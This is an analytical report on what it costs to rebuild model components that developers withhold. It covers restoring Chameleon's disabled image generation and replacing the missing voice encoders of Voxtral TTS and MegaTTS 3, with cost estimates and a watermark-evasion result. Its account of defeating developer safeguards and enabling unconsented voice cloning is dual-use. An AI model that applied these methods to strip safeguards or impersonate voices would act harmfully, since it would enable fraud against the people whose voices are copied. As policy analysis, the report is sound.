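# What It Costs to Rebuild Withheld AI Model Components from Openly Released Parts

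## What developers withhold from open releases, and what rebuilding it takes

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many such releases are incomplete. The published version may describe pictures but not draw them, or speak only in a few ready-made voices, while the company that trained it keeps a fuller version on its own servers. Outsiders often use the released parts to rebuild what is missing. Restoration is any such work that gives a released model the withheld ability, whether or not it reproduces the original weights. It takes compute, data, skilled labour and time. An estimate of these means little without a stated level of quality, since a rough substitute usually takes far less than an exact one.

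The cost of rebuilding a withheld component matters because a developer cannot take back a release. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune its two open models to bypass their refusals, and that it would then have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. Safety training is part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can try to train it away. Withholding a component may protect better, because outsiders cannot tamper with a part they don't have, but only while that part remains expensive to replace.

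### The parts of a model

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through long chains of multiplication and addition. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in those chains that training adjusts.

Some models, such as Meta's Chameleon, take in and produce both text and images. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Images need an encoder, a network that turns a picture (or, in other models, a sound) into numbers the rest of the model can use. Chameleon's encoder converts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a fixed codebook of 8,192, according to *MoMa* (2024). The backbone, the large pretrained network that does most of the computing, then processes the mixed sequence of text and image tokens. The last layer, the output head, turns the backbone's internal state into a score for every possible next token.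 The software uses those scores to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. To produce text, the software looks up the letters for each token. To produce a picture, the model generates 1,024 image tokens, and a decoder, the encoder's counterpart, converts them into an image file, according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024).

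These parts differ greatly in size. The smaller of OpenAI's two models, gpt-oss-20b, has an internal state of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Its output head has one weight for each pairing of a number and a token, or about 579 million weights, which is under 3 percent of the model's 20.9 billion. The backbone of the voice generator Voxtral TTS is also much larger than its audio parts. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) gives 3.4 billion parameters for the backbone and 300 million for the audio encoder and decoder together. Someone who has the backbone and lacks only one of the parts around it therefore already has most of what is expensive to build.

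Many models join a separately trained image encoder to a text backbone instead of putting words and images into one shared vocabulary. An adapter, a small trained module, converts the encoder's output into a form the backbone can process. The backbone may need little or no change.

### Training some weights and freezing the rest

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs a lot of hardware because the training software has to store several extra numbers for each one. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the usual requirement at about ten times as many chips as are needed to run the same model.

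Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained only a correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets how many numbers there are to train. A matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, the width of the language model GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. At rank 4, B and A together have 98,304. Across the whole of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training to roughly a third. The correction fitted in a file of 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for the full model.

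A correction this small has limited capacity. In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently when the data exceeded that capacity. It also did worse when applied only to the attention layers, which are the layers Hu and colleagues adapted. LoRA is therefore probably better suited to restorations that redirect an existing ability of the backbone than to those that must teach it a large body of new material.

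### Four situations

How much work a restorer faces depends on where the missing ability was when the developer published the model.

A withheld ability may already be in the download with its output disabled, as image generation is in the public version of Chameleon. The backbone has had the training that produced the ability, about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images in Chameleon's case, but a block near the end of the generation process prevents its use. If the block is a line of software that discards image tokens, deleting the line may be enough. If the developer has altered the weights that score those tokens, the restorer has to retrain them but can leave nearly everything else unchanged.

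A developer may instead withhold a separate component file. Voxtral TTS produces speech in the voice of a short recording, using an encoder that turns the recording into codes. Without the encoder, users are limited to voices the developer has already encoded. The restorer must build a new network, though a small one. Its target is unusually exact because the published parts accept codes in only one format, which narrows the search. The restorer can also test the new encoder by running a recording through it and the published decoder, then comparing the output with the original. In such a case, compute may matter less than the skill to work out the format.

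When a model lacks a modality, its weights contain no hidden version of it to recover. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on text alone, so to add vision, a restorer has to bring in an image encoder from elsewhere, train an adapter, and collect examples that pair images with text. The restorer can still use the language ability of the released model. There is no original vision model to match, so success means reaching a chosen score on a vision test.

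Finally, the developer may withhold a whole variant of the model, and the difficulty of rebuilding it varies widely. One example is the base model, which is trained only to predict text, before further training makes an assistant of it. OpenAI released gpt-oss only after that further training. The published weights presumably still contain the base model's knowledge, so rebuilding it means undoing a change in behaviour without the original to check against. A developer may also withhold its flagship, the most capable model of a family. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Whatever makes Muse Wonder better is probably spread through the whole network, so outsiders can't recreate it by replacing one known component. Fortune's *Meta brandishes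 open source AI models again* (2026) describes how Meta made its small Glimmer models by distillation, training them to learn from the larger Muse Spark. Outsiders trying to build a larger model from a smaller one don't have the larger model's weights, and at worst they face something close to the cost of training a flagship themselves.

One release can fall under several of these headings. The gpt-oss models lack both a modality and a variant, and rebuilding one takes quite different work from rebuilding the other.

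### The compute arithmetic

Two short sums cover most of the compute figures that restorers report. The first estimates how much calculation a training run takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As *CWM* (2025) derives it, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much, because it computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for each layer's inputs, so that the error signal can reach the layers before it. Two operations plus four make six:

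training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this estimate, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still treats the underlying count as the usual convention. The estimate leaves out the part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a fraction of their weights, it should use only the active parameters. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The estimate therefore uses 42 billion, although the hardware still has to hold all 816 billion.

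PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces the European Commission's example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, taken from its guidance on general-purpose AI models. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the figure in the guidance.

When most weights are frozen, their gradients no longer need to be computed, and training takes about four operations per weight per token instead of six. Thinking Machines arrives at the same ratio for LoRA, slightly more than two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning. The saving isn't larger because the error signal still has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the weights being trained. For an adapter at the input end, it has to travel through all of them. If only the output head is trained, the signal can stop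 there, and the backbone needs only the two operations of the forward pass.

Applying LoRA to the 3.8-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens of new data would take about 4 × 3.8 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the compute used in the original run. Nearly all of the reduction comes from using 33,000 times fewer tokens, rather than from freezing weights. So few tokens can suffice because the original training already supplied most of the required knowledge.

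The second sum turns machine time into money:

compute bill = GPU-hours × hourly price

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. In late November 2026, the implied rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip was $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Renting eight H100s for a day to rebuild a withheld component uses 192 GPU-hours and costs about $566. For comparison, OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b used 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $6.2 million at the same price.

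These cost estimates are rough. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that price with a median advertised price of $3.53. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is $5.8 million at the transaction price and $7.4 million at the advertised price. The type of chip matters more. An hour on the newer B200 cost $9.52 in November, so a count of GPU-hours gives little idea of the cost unless the type of GPU is known.

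Converting FLOP to GPU-hours also requires knowing the speed that the chips actually reach. Another model in the Commission's guidance took 370,000 H100-hours for 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 490 trillion operations per second per chip. At that rate, the LoRA run above would finish in under an hour and cost less than three dollars. Small teams seldom run their hardware so efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed, the run would cost about $26.

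What to count depends on the purpose of the count. For models that may pose systemic risk, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines include the compute used to train any existing weights a developer builds on and to generate non-public synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. Restoration cost leaves out the existing weights, since the restorer got them for free, but it should include the discarded samples. A fuller formula would add the cost of failed runs, data and labour to that of the successful run.

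### Why developers hold parts back

Developers withhold components out of fear of misuse and out of commercial interest. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because the ability that is most dangerous if misused is often the one customers will pay for. Mistral advertises that Voxtral TTS can adapt to a voice from as little as three seconds of audio, which is useful to both call centres and impersonators. The company sells access to the full system at $0.016 per thousand characters. The open weights come with "several reference voices" and a licence that forbids commercial use. Mistral does not mention in its announcement that an encoder is missing or explain why.

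The EU's AI Act also influences what developers withhold. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so a developer would not get the exemption by opening its most powerful model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) made this point about Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had released without saying whether it would later release the weights. A partial release can still qualify, because under European Commission guidelines a developer may sell a premium version with advanced features alongside the open model, provided the open model remains free to obtain and use.

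Sometimes the developer has not finished building or testing the missing part. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a delay from a decision never to publish it.

Developers who explain why they withhold components tend to do so briefly. Alexandr Wang of Meta told Bloomberg, according to Kitson, that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention Muse Wonder. Restorations are harder to judge when the motive for withholding is unclear, because the motive determines how good a rebuild has to be to defeat the purpose. For example, a crude copy of Mistral's voice encoder may not draw any customers away from the company but still be good enough for a fraudulent phone call.

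## Chameleon: switching image generation back on

Meta trained Chameleon to produce images the same way it produces text, then published it with image output disabled. Meta (2024) released two sizes on 18 June 2024, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (outside researchers usually call the larger one Chameleon-30B). Both accept any mixture of text and images but return only text. In a brief explanation, Meta said it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly but recognised that "risks remain", which it didn't name, and that it was not releasing the image generation model for the time being. It hoped researchers would use the published models to design new detection and mitigation strategies.

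Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) lets anyone modify the models and share the results for noncommercial research, but it forbids users to "enable functionality disabled by Meta". Meta's acceptable use policy repeats the ban. On a plain reading, restoring image output breaks the licence even when done for noncommercial research. The ban did not stop Chern, Su and colleagues, who restored image output in *ANOLE* (2024) and published the result under their own names on 8 July 2024, 20 days after Meta's release. They distributed the new weights under Meta's licence.

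### Image tokens and the output head

Chameleon's encoder turns a picture into 1,024 tokens. It reduces the picture to a grid of 32 by 32 cells, matches each cell to the nearest of the codebook's 8,192 entries, and keeps only the index of that entry as the token. The tokens run row by row from the top and can appear anywhere in a sequence of text. In training, the model learned to predict each text or image token from the ones before it, so examples with a caption before the picture trained it to generate images from descriptions. The decoder, which Meta's engineers call the image detokenizer, turns the tokens back into a picture.

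The output head holds a row of weights, w_t, for each token t in the vocabulary. With h as the backbone's internal state, the token's score and its probability are

z_t = w_t · h  and  p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Nearly all the work goes into computing h, which has to reflect both what the caption asks for and what the model has drawn so far. The head only compares h with each row. Anyone who overwrites the rows for image tokens therefore stops the model from drawing, but leaves everything it learned about pictures in place.

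The published weights look as though Meta did something of this kind. The Anole team's follow-up article, *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models* (ICLR Blogposts), includes a plot of the published output head in which the values for image tokens are visibly abnormal, as if someone had added noise to them. Meta did not explain in its announcement how it disabled image output, so outsiders can't be sure that it scrambled these values on purpose. The published model could also describe pictures well, so its encoder and backbone were evidently working, which gave the team another reason to suspect the head.

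### Anole's half-hour of training

Chern and colleagues froze most of the model and trained only the output-head weights for image tokens, which they put at fewer than 40 million parameters. That figure is consistent with the model's dimensions. *Transfusion* (2024), which trained its own copies of the Chameleon design for comparison, gives an internal state of 4,096 numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each of the 8,192 image tokens needs one weight for each of those numbers, which makes 33.6 million weights, or just under half a percent of the model.

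The training set was 5,859 pictures from the art portion of LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. Training took around 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips, or 4 GPU-hours. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, the late-2026 price of the newer H100, that would cost about $12, not counting the labour of finding the fault and writing the training code.

So little training was enough partly because the problem is mathematically easy. With the backbone frozen, h is a fixed list of numbers at every position in every training picture. Fitting the rows to those lists is a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method in which training can't get stuck in a poor solution on the way to the best one. The amount of calculation is small too. The pictures come to about 6 million tokens, and the follow-up article mentions three passes through them, or 18 million. At two operations per weight per token,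 the run needed roughly

2 × 7 billion × 18 million ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Training the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on 10 trillion tokens, at six operations each, took about 4.2 × 10²³, or 1.7 million times as much.

The gap in data is just as wide. *Transfusion* lists 3.5 billion images and 6 trillion text tokens for Chameleon's training. (At 1,024 tokens per image, the images come to 3.6 trillion tokens, which together with the text fits the total of about 10 trillion that Meta's engineers give.) *Anole* used roughly one image for every 600,000 that Meta used.

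An experiment in the ICLR Blogposts article is the best evidence that those 5,859 pictures taught the model almost nothing about what things look like. Starting again from the published Chameleon, the team trained its output head on just four photographs of faces, and the resulting model could draw camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. Four pictures contain at most 4,096 tokens, so at least half of the 8,192 image tokens never appeared in training as a correct answer. The model's knowledge of what camels look like must have come from the frozen backbone. The team published a selection of these pictures rather than a score, so we don't know how good they were on average.

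The team found that training the head on more pictures added little, as expected if the backbone supplies everything. Another 30,000 high-quality images brought no noticeable improvement. A further 100,000, made with the commercial generator Midjourney, gave somewhat better faces and waterfalls, but the model still left out things named in the prompt, such as a guitar in someone's hands. It did no better on prompts taken from the new training set.

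Training the whole model did not help at first either. With the same settings and pictures that had worked for the head, full fine-tuning produced only stripes. In later attempts the training error fell from about 5 to 0.005, but the new pictures were chaotic, which suggests that the model had nearly memorised its examples. The team had more success after adding a second measure of error, which compared each generated picture as a whole with the original instead of checking it token by token. In this case, training only the head was both the cheapest method and the most reliable, and training more than the head required further research.

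### Two other restorations

A second group, behind the open-source training software Align-Anything, restored the 7-billion-parameter model in much the same way. Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline* describes retraining the output head on 4,600 pictures from the same art collection, but elsewhere refers to the full collection. It gives no compute figure or date. The group tested its model against Anole, so it knew of that work, and its success is better evidence that the method is easy to repeat than that others would have found it independently.

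Their first version, AA-Chameleon-7B-Base, could generate images but often didn't. In two of the three examples they published, including a request to give a photograph a vintage look, it replied with text alone. The group then fine-tuned it on conversations that mix text and pictures to produce the Plus version. GPT-4o compared this version's answers with Anole's on 500 prompts, preferring Plus on 240 and Anole on 175, with 85 ties. Because it judged whole answers, including the text, the result may owe as much to Plus being better at including a picture when one is wanted as to the pictures themselves.

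*Lumina-mGPT* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) was a far more expensive and ambitious project, meant to generate photorealistic pictures in any shape, at up to about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The team started from Chameleon because they could not afford to pretrain such a model themselves. They fine-tuned it on 10 million image-text pairs in three stages of rising resolution, starting with small pictures, which take less compute to process and teach general composition, before moving to larger ones for fine detail. They also added tokens that state a picture's height and width and mark the end of each row, because the same 1,024 image tokens could otherwise describe a square or a long strip.

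Training the 7-billion-parameter version took seven days on 32 A100s, or 5,376 GPU-hours. It used 1,344 times as much compute as Anole and about 1,700 times as many pictures. At the H100 price, it would cost around $16,000, which a small company or a determined hobbyist with savings could still afford.

The extra spending improved results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture matches the objects, counts and colours specified in its prompt. Lumina-mGPT scored 0.56, against 0.39 for Meta's withheld version of Chameleon. It roughly matched SDXL, a popular open image generator, at 0.55, and trailed OpenAI's DALL-E 3, at 0.67. Some of the gain probably came from the new data. But Lumina-Next, a generator of a different design trained on the same image-text pairs, scored only 0.46, so Chameleon's pretraining seems to have helped as well.

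Lumina-mGPT also has a weakness that came with Meta's download. Chameleon's encoder and decoder lose fine detail, especially in faces and lettering, and Liu and colleagues concluded that this largely sets the upper limit on picture quality. A restorer who wants to exceed that limit has to replace the encoder and decoder too. Liu and colleagues attributed other faults, such as people and animals with implausible limbs, to too little training and data.

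### How much of the original came back

Nobody outside Meta can compare Anole directly with the withheld model. Meta evidently kept a working version, since *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* reports that its engineers timed image generation at about 160 seconds per picture on one A100 before they optimised it. Outsiders can judge the withheld model's image quality only from published scores. Besides the 0.39 on GenEval, *Transfusion* lists a score of 26.74 for Chameleon on a test of how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs, where lower is better and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39.

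Chern and colleagues reported neither measure for Anole. Their evaluation consists of sample images with prompts and favourable commentary, without a benchmark, human ratings or a random selection of outputs. They also did not test their claim that Anole keeps Chameleon's text ability, though the method makes this likely. The backbone and the rows for text tokens are unchanged, so every text token gets the same score as before for the same input. Text could get worse only if an image token wrongly outscored the text tokens.

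The team's own accounts conflict on how well the model follows prompts. The model card, Hugging Face's *Anole*, cites preliminary tests and claims an "exceptional ability to follow nuanced instructions". The paper lists precise instruction-following among the things still to improve, and the follow-up article says the model struggles with it. One prompt asked for a city at night with pedestrians, but the picture had no pedestrians. The follow-up deserves more weight because the team wrote it after many more experiments and had no obvious reason to play down its own model.

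That article also comes closest to a comparison with Meta's version. After full fine-tuning, the team's 7-billion-parameter model scored "over 0.39" on GenEval, which the team called comparable to the unreleased Chameleon. This result can be expressed as a recovery rate, the share of the gap between the published model and the withheld original that a restoration closes on a given test. The published Chameleon generates no images and so scores zero. The fully tuned model therefore recovered slightly more than 100 percent, and Lumina-mGPT about 144 percent. The rate for the $12 version of Anole is unknown. The article doesn't report the data or compute behind the 0.39, and that score should not be credited to half an hour of training.

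These percentages are also less impressive than they sound, because the original model scored low. Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights were already public, scores 0.43 on GenEval in *Transfusion*'s table. On this benchmark, Meta was withholding a weaker image generator than the one anyone could download. Chameleon could also write and illustrate an answer in one pass with a single model, but GenEval does not test this.

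*Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) independently compared Anole with other systems using human ratings and found it significantly behind GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Nano Banana, and the open models FLUX and BAGEL. The gap came mainly from image editing, which Chern and colleagues had not trained Anole to do, and the number of ratings was small. Most of those rivals are also newer, so the result reflects the field's progress more than how much of Chameleon the restorers recovered.

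Anole restored Chameleon's image generation without any safeguards Meta might have built into a public image generator. Meta had safety-tuned the models it published, but those models produced only text. Chern and colleagues warned that they had not aligned Anole's image output and asked users to report worrying behaviour.

### Research that followed

The Anole team's method also worked on the 30-billion-parameter version of Chameleon, which produced more detailed pictures and scored about 10 percent higher on GenEval than the smaller model under the same training conditions. But the restored ability was easy to lose. Anole stopped producing pictures after fine-tuning on text alone. When the team trained it on a mixture of text conversations and captioned pictures, it could still produce both text and pictures but could no longer alternate between them within one answer.

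*Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) trained a model to draw its intermediate steps while solving spatial problems, and found that this held up better in complex cases than reasoning in words alone. The paper names Chameleon-7B as its base model. Meta's released version cannot generate images, so the experiment depended on a restored output head, either Anole's or an equivalent. Anole has also served as a baseline for newer systems, for instance in *A High-Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation* (2025).

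## Voxtral TTS and MegaTTS 3: replacing a missing voice encoder

Chern and colleagues only had to retrain one layer of a network they already had. Outsiders who want to copy voices with Mistral's Voxtral TTS or ByteDance's MegaTTS 3 are missing the entire voice encoder. But both companies published the matching decoder, from which outsiders can infer much of what a replacement encoder has to do.

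### How a speech model copies a voice

Voxtral TTS, which Mistral released in late March 2026, represents speech as a sequence of codes, much as Chameleon represents pictures. Its encoder cuts a recording into 80-millisecond frames and turns each frame into 37 codes (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026, *Voxtral TTS*). The backbone receives the codes of a short recording, called the voice prompt, followed by the text to speak. It then predicts one code for each new frame, a smaller network predicts the other 36, and the decoder converts the finished frames into sound.

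The model copies the voice because Mistral trained it to predict the codes of a target recording from a voice prompt and the text of that recording. The prompt was the best available clue to how the target would sound, so the model learned to carry over voice, accent and rhythm. It can do the same for speakers who weren't in its training data.

Without the encoder, users can choose only from the 20 preset voices listed in Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the model's information page. According to vLLM's *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model with the open-source program vLLM, supplying a voice recording instead produces an error about missing encoder weights.

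Mistral's information page directs anyone who wants a custom voice to its platform, and its *Speech Generation* documentation shows that the paid service accepts a reference clip. The newer Voxtral TTS 3 also offers cloned voices through that service. Mistral tightened its licence with this model too. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) says that earlier Voxtral models allowed commercial use. The motive for withholding the encoder therefore looks at least partly commercial, though Mistral has not explained it.

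Users soon asked on the model's Hugging Face page why cloning doesn't work and why Mistral did not open the model fully. One poster advertises 3.2 billion voices, apparently made by blending the presets. Blending produces variety, but an impersonator needs the voice of a particular person.

### What the decoder reveals about the encoder

One of the 37 codes in each frame is semantic and picks an entry from a codebook of 8,192. Mistral trained it to line up with the internal state of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, so that it would follow the words. The other 36 are acoustic, and each takes one of 21 levels. A choice among n options carries log₂ n bits, and there are 12.5 frames a second, so the codes carry

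12.5 × (log₂ 8,192 + 36 × log₂ 21) = 12.5 × (13 + 158.1) ≈ 2,139 bits per second

Uncompressed sound at Voxtral's sampling rate and the usual 16 bits per sample takes 384,000 bits per second, about 180 times as many as the compressed codes. Eight seconds of speech compress to 100 frames, or 3,700 codes, which would fit in about two kilobytes.

A replacement encoder has to use exactly this format. The semantic codebook is among the released files, as a repackaged version of the model, Hugging Face's *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, confirms. The decoder also fixes what each combination of codes sounds like. If x is a recording, c a sequence of codes, D the decoder and d a measure of how different two sounds are, the encoder's task is to find the c that makes

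d(D(c), x)

as small as possible. Anyone with the decoder can calculate this for any recording and any candidate codes, so a restorer needs neither transcripts nor access to the original encoder. Mistral had a harder problem, since it had to train encoder and decoder together and settle on a code in the process. It also published the encoder's design and training method in the paper, so it withheld only the trained weights.

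However, the backbone may generate poor speech from a sequence of codes even if the sequence decodes to a perfect copy of the recording. Different sequences can decode to nearly the same sound, and Mistral trained the backbone only on those its own encoder produced. The semantic code is the most likely to cause trouble, because Mistral trained it to match Whisper as well as to reproduce sound, and decoding shows only whether the sound matches.

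### Searching for the codes of one recording

A restorer can copy a voice without building an encoder. An article on the website Towards Data Science, summarised by daily.dev, describes a search for the codes of a single recording. Each frame has about 3 × 10⁵¹ possibilities, far too many to try at random, so the article's author used gradient descent. This method normally adjusts a network's weights during training, but here the decoder's weights stayed fixed and the codes were adjusted instead. The computer decodes a first guess, measures how far the result is from the recording, works out which changes to the codes would bring it closer, and repeats. Working out those changes requires passing the error back through the decoder, which is possible only because Mistral published the decoder's weights.

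Two features make this harder than retraining Chameleon's output head. The decoder is a deep network, so the search can get stuck in a poor solution. The codes also change in fixed steps, so a small adjustment has no effect until it reaches the next step. The author used a standard approximation that ignores the steps when choosing the direction of each change. The author judged closeness by comparing the sound frequencies of two recordings and measuring whether they seem to come from the same speaker.

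The search took about an hour on an Apple M-series computer for eight seconds of audio, well over the three seconds that Mistral advertises as enough for a clone. The compute is practically free for someone who owns such a machine, and an hour on a rented H100, a much faster chip, costs only about $3. The search has to be repeated for each new voice, so a thousand voices would take the Apple computer about six weeks. That would hinder a company that wanted to offer cloning to its customers, but hardly a fraudster who wanted to imitate one person.

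The quality of the clones is less clear. daily.dev describes the cloning as approximate and gives no scores. The author found that the decoder is robust to changes in the codes, which helps the search because it can match the sound without finding the original codes. But this also means that many code sequences fit a recording about equally well, and the search can't determine which one Mistral's encoder would have chosen. The author also concluded that the semantic codes do not really encode the meaning of words. If so, they probably describe sound more than their name suggests, and matching the sound should recover most of what they contain.

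A proper test would compare these clones with those from Mistral's complete system. *Voxtral TTS* reports that the complete system scored 0.786 for voice similarity in English, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.489 for the commercial generator ElevenLabs Flash v2.5. Human judges preferred Voxtral's clones to those from Flash v2.5 in 68.4 percent of comparisons across nine languages. The search method has no equivalent scores, so its recovery rate is unknown.

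### Training a replacement encoder

Training an encoder takes more work at first, but each new voice then needs only one pass through the network. The restorer trains a new network, E, so that D(E(x)) comes close to x across a large collection of speech, while keeping the decoder, D, frozen.

Published results for a trained Voxtral encoder are hard to find, but a rough estimate of the compute is possible. The encoder and decoder mirror each other and have about 300 million parameters between them, or 150 million each. Their layers handle between 12.5 and 100 positions for every second of audio, about 47 on average. Training takes six operations for each encoder weight and four for each frozen decoder weight, which gives

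10 × 150 million × 47 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of audio

The amount of audio needed is the least certain part of the estimate. *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) retrained a different encoder and decoder with 300 passes through about 100 hours of speech, or 30,000 hours in total. Training an encoder for Voxtral on that much audio would take 7.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 30 times as much as Anole. It would cost $13 at the chip speed in the European Commission's example, or about $130 at a tenth of that speed. Zhao and colleagues started from a working system, so a new encoder may need considerably more audio. The estimate also leaves out failed runs and the extra networks that developers often train to judge sound quality. Even at ten times the higher figure, or $1,300, the compute would cost less than a single eight-GPU machine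 of the kind AI laboratories use by the hundred.

Someone did produce a replacement encoder for MegaTTS 3. Jiang, Ren and colleagues first described the model in *MegaTTS 3* in February 2025, and ByteDance released it on 22 March. The model's encoder compresses speech into 25 frames a second, and ByteDance says the decoder can reconstruct the original from these frames almost without loss.

ByteDance withheld the encoder, citing "security issues", and set up an approval procedure instead. Users could submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and once ByteDance had checked that a voice raised no safety concerns, it would publish the encoded version for anyone to use. These published files also gave restorers examples of what the missing encoder produces. ByteDance also disclosed that it had based the encoder and decoder mainly on WavTokenizer, a published design. The model's Apache licence allows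 modification, so restorers did not face the ban that Meta had placed on re-enabling Chameleon's image output.

At least one user, twpc, asked for the encoder, arguing in *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3* that releasing it would let the community find and fix vulnerabilities. This argument is stronger for software bugs than for voice cloning, where the danger comes from the system working as intended.

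A developer using the name ACoderPassBy then published an unofficial encoder. Hugging Face's *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a demonstration page, credits this encoder and lets visitors upload a clip and hear typed text in the cloned voice. The file history of one copy, sani2024's *MyTTS*, dates the code to about late July 2025, four months after ByteDance's release, though the encoder itself may be older. Another user, drbaph, offered the model with its audio components as a 4.39-gigabyte download, *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*. ACoderPassBy seems to have been the first to restore the encoder, and later users needed only a download or a web browser. ByteDance's approval procedure therefore kept the general public from cloning voices with the model for about four months at most.

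These pages give no figures for compute, data or hours of work. The four months are a poor guide to the effort, because ACoderPassBy may have worked on the encoder throughout or started a week before publishing it. The quality of the result is almost as uncertain. The demonstration's maker calls it "by no means the best voice cloning solution" but says it works pretty well for some purposes. Without a comparison with ByteDance's encoder, nobody can tell whether the faults come from the replacement or from MegaTTS 3. The remark also implies that better cloning tools were already available, which limits how much ByteDance could achieve by withholding its encoder.

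### Kyutai's voice embedding

The French research lab Kyutai gave a fuller explanation than Mistral or ByteDance for withholding its voice encoder. Its model Kyutai TTS, released in July 2025, copies a voice from a ten-second sample. The encoder turns that sample into a voice embedding, a set of numbers describing the voice. Kyutai withheld the encoder so that people's voices would be cloned only with their consent. It published hundreds of ready-made voices and invited people to donate their own.

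Kyutai also considered watermarking, which hides an inaudible signal in generated speech so that software can later identify it. It decided against this because users can easily switch off watermarking in an open model. In its early experiments, encoding and decoding the audio with Mimi, Kyutai's published codec (an encoder and decoder pair), also removed every watermark that existing speech generators used.

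A replacement for Kyutai's missing network would be harder to test than one for Mistral's. Kyutai's voice embedding goes into the speech model itself, not into Mimi's decoder, so a restorer has to generate new speech with a model of 1.8 billion parameters and judge whether the voice is right. That is slower than running a small decoder. It is also less exact, because there is no original recording of the new sentence to compare with.

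It is unclear whether anyone has rebuilt the network, but there has been less reason to try since January 2026, when Kyutai released *Pocket TTS*, a smaller model that copies voices from any audio file. It has 100 million parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop processor. Its terms of use forbid cloning a voice without explicit and lawful consent, but the software does not enforce this. The older model still relies on the collection of approved voices.

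### An encoder that rejects watermarked speech

Zhao and colleagues proposed a compromise where the developer publishes the encoder but trains it to fail on protected voices. People would add a watermark to their own recordings before posting them online. The encoder should turn these recordings into the codes for silence, leaving the speech model with little to copy. A separate watermark check would be easy to delete from open-source software, so the team built this behavior into the encoder's weights. They trained the encoder and decoder on equal shares of clean and watermarked speech, with the goal of reproducing the clean recordings and outputting silence for the watermarked ones. They then trained VALL-E, an existing voice-cloning model design, on the resulting codes.

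The refusal worked fairly well. Speech generated from watermarked prompts had a word error rate of 51 percent, against 15 percent for clean prompts, and listeners rated it 1.27 on average, against 3.64. Legitimate users lost little quality, since a version with an ordinary encoder scored 3.74 on clean prompts.

An attacker might edit a recording to hide its watermark, so the team included common edits in the training. The system told watermarked from clean recordings with 89 percent accuracy, averaged over unedited speech and 14 kinds of edit, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Zhao and colleagues set aside three of the edits that caused trouble, including changes of speed, because they also spoiled clones of clean speech. But lowering the volume cut accuracy to 53.5 percent and did much less damage to clones of clean speech. Clones from quieter watermarked recordings had a voice similarity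 of 0.81, close to the 0.85 for clones from equally quiet clean recordings. Some protection remained, since the clones from watermarked recordings had more wrong words, 32 percent compared with 18 percent.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not protect voices without a watermark, or with a type of watermark the encoder was not trained on. This leaves nearly every recording already online unprotected. Withholding the encoder also protects the people in those recordings, as long as nobody replaces it, but it blocks users who have permission to clone a voice.

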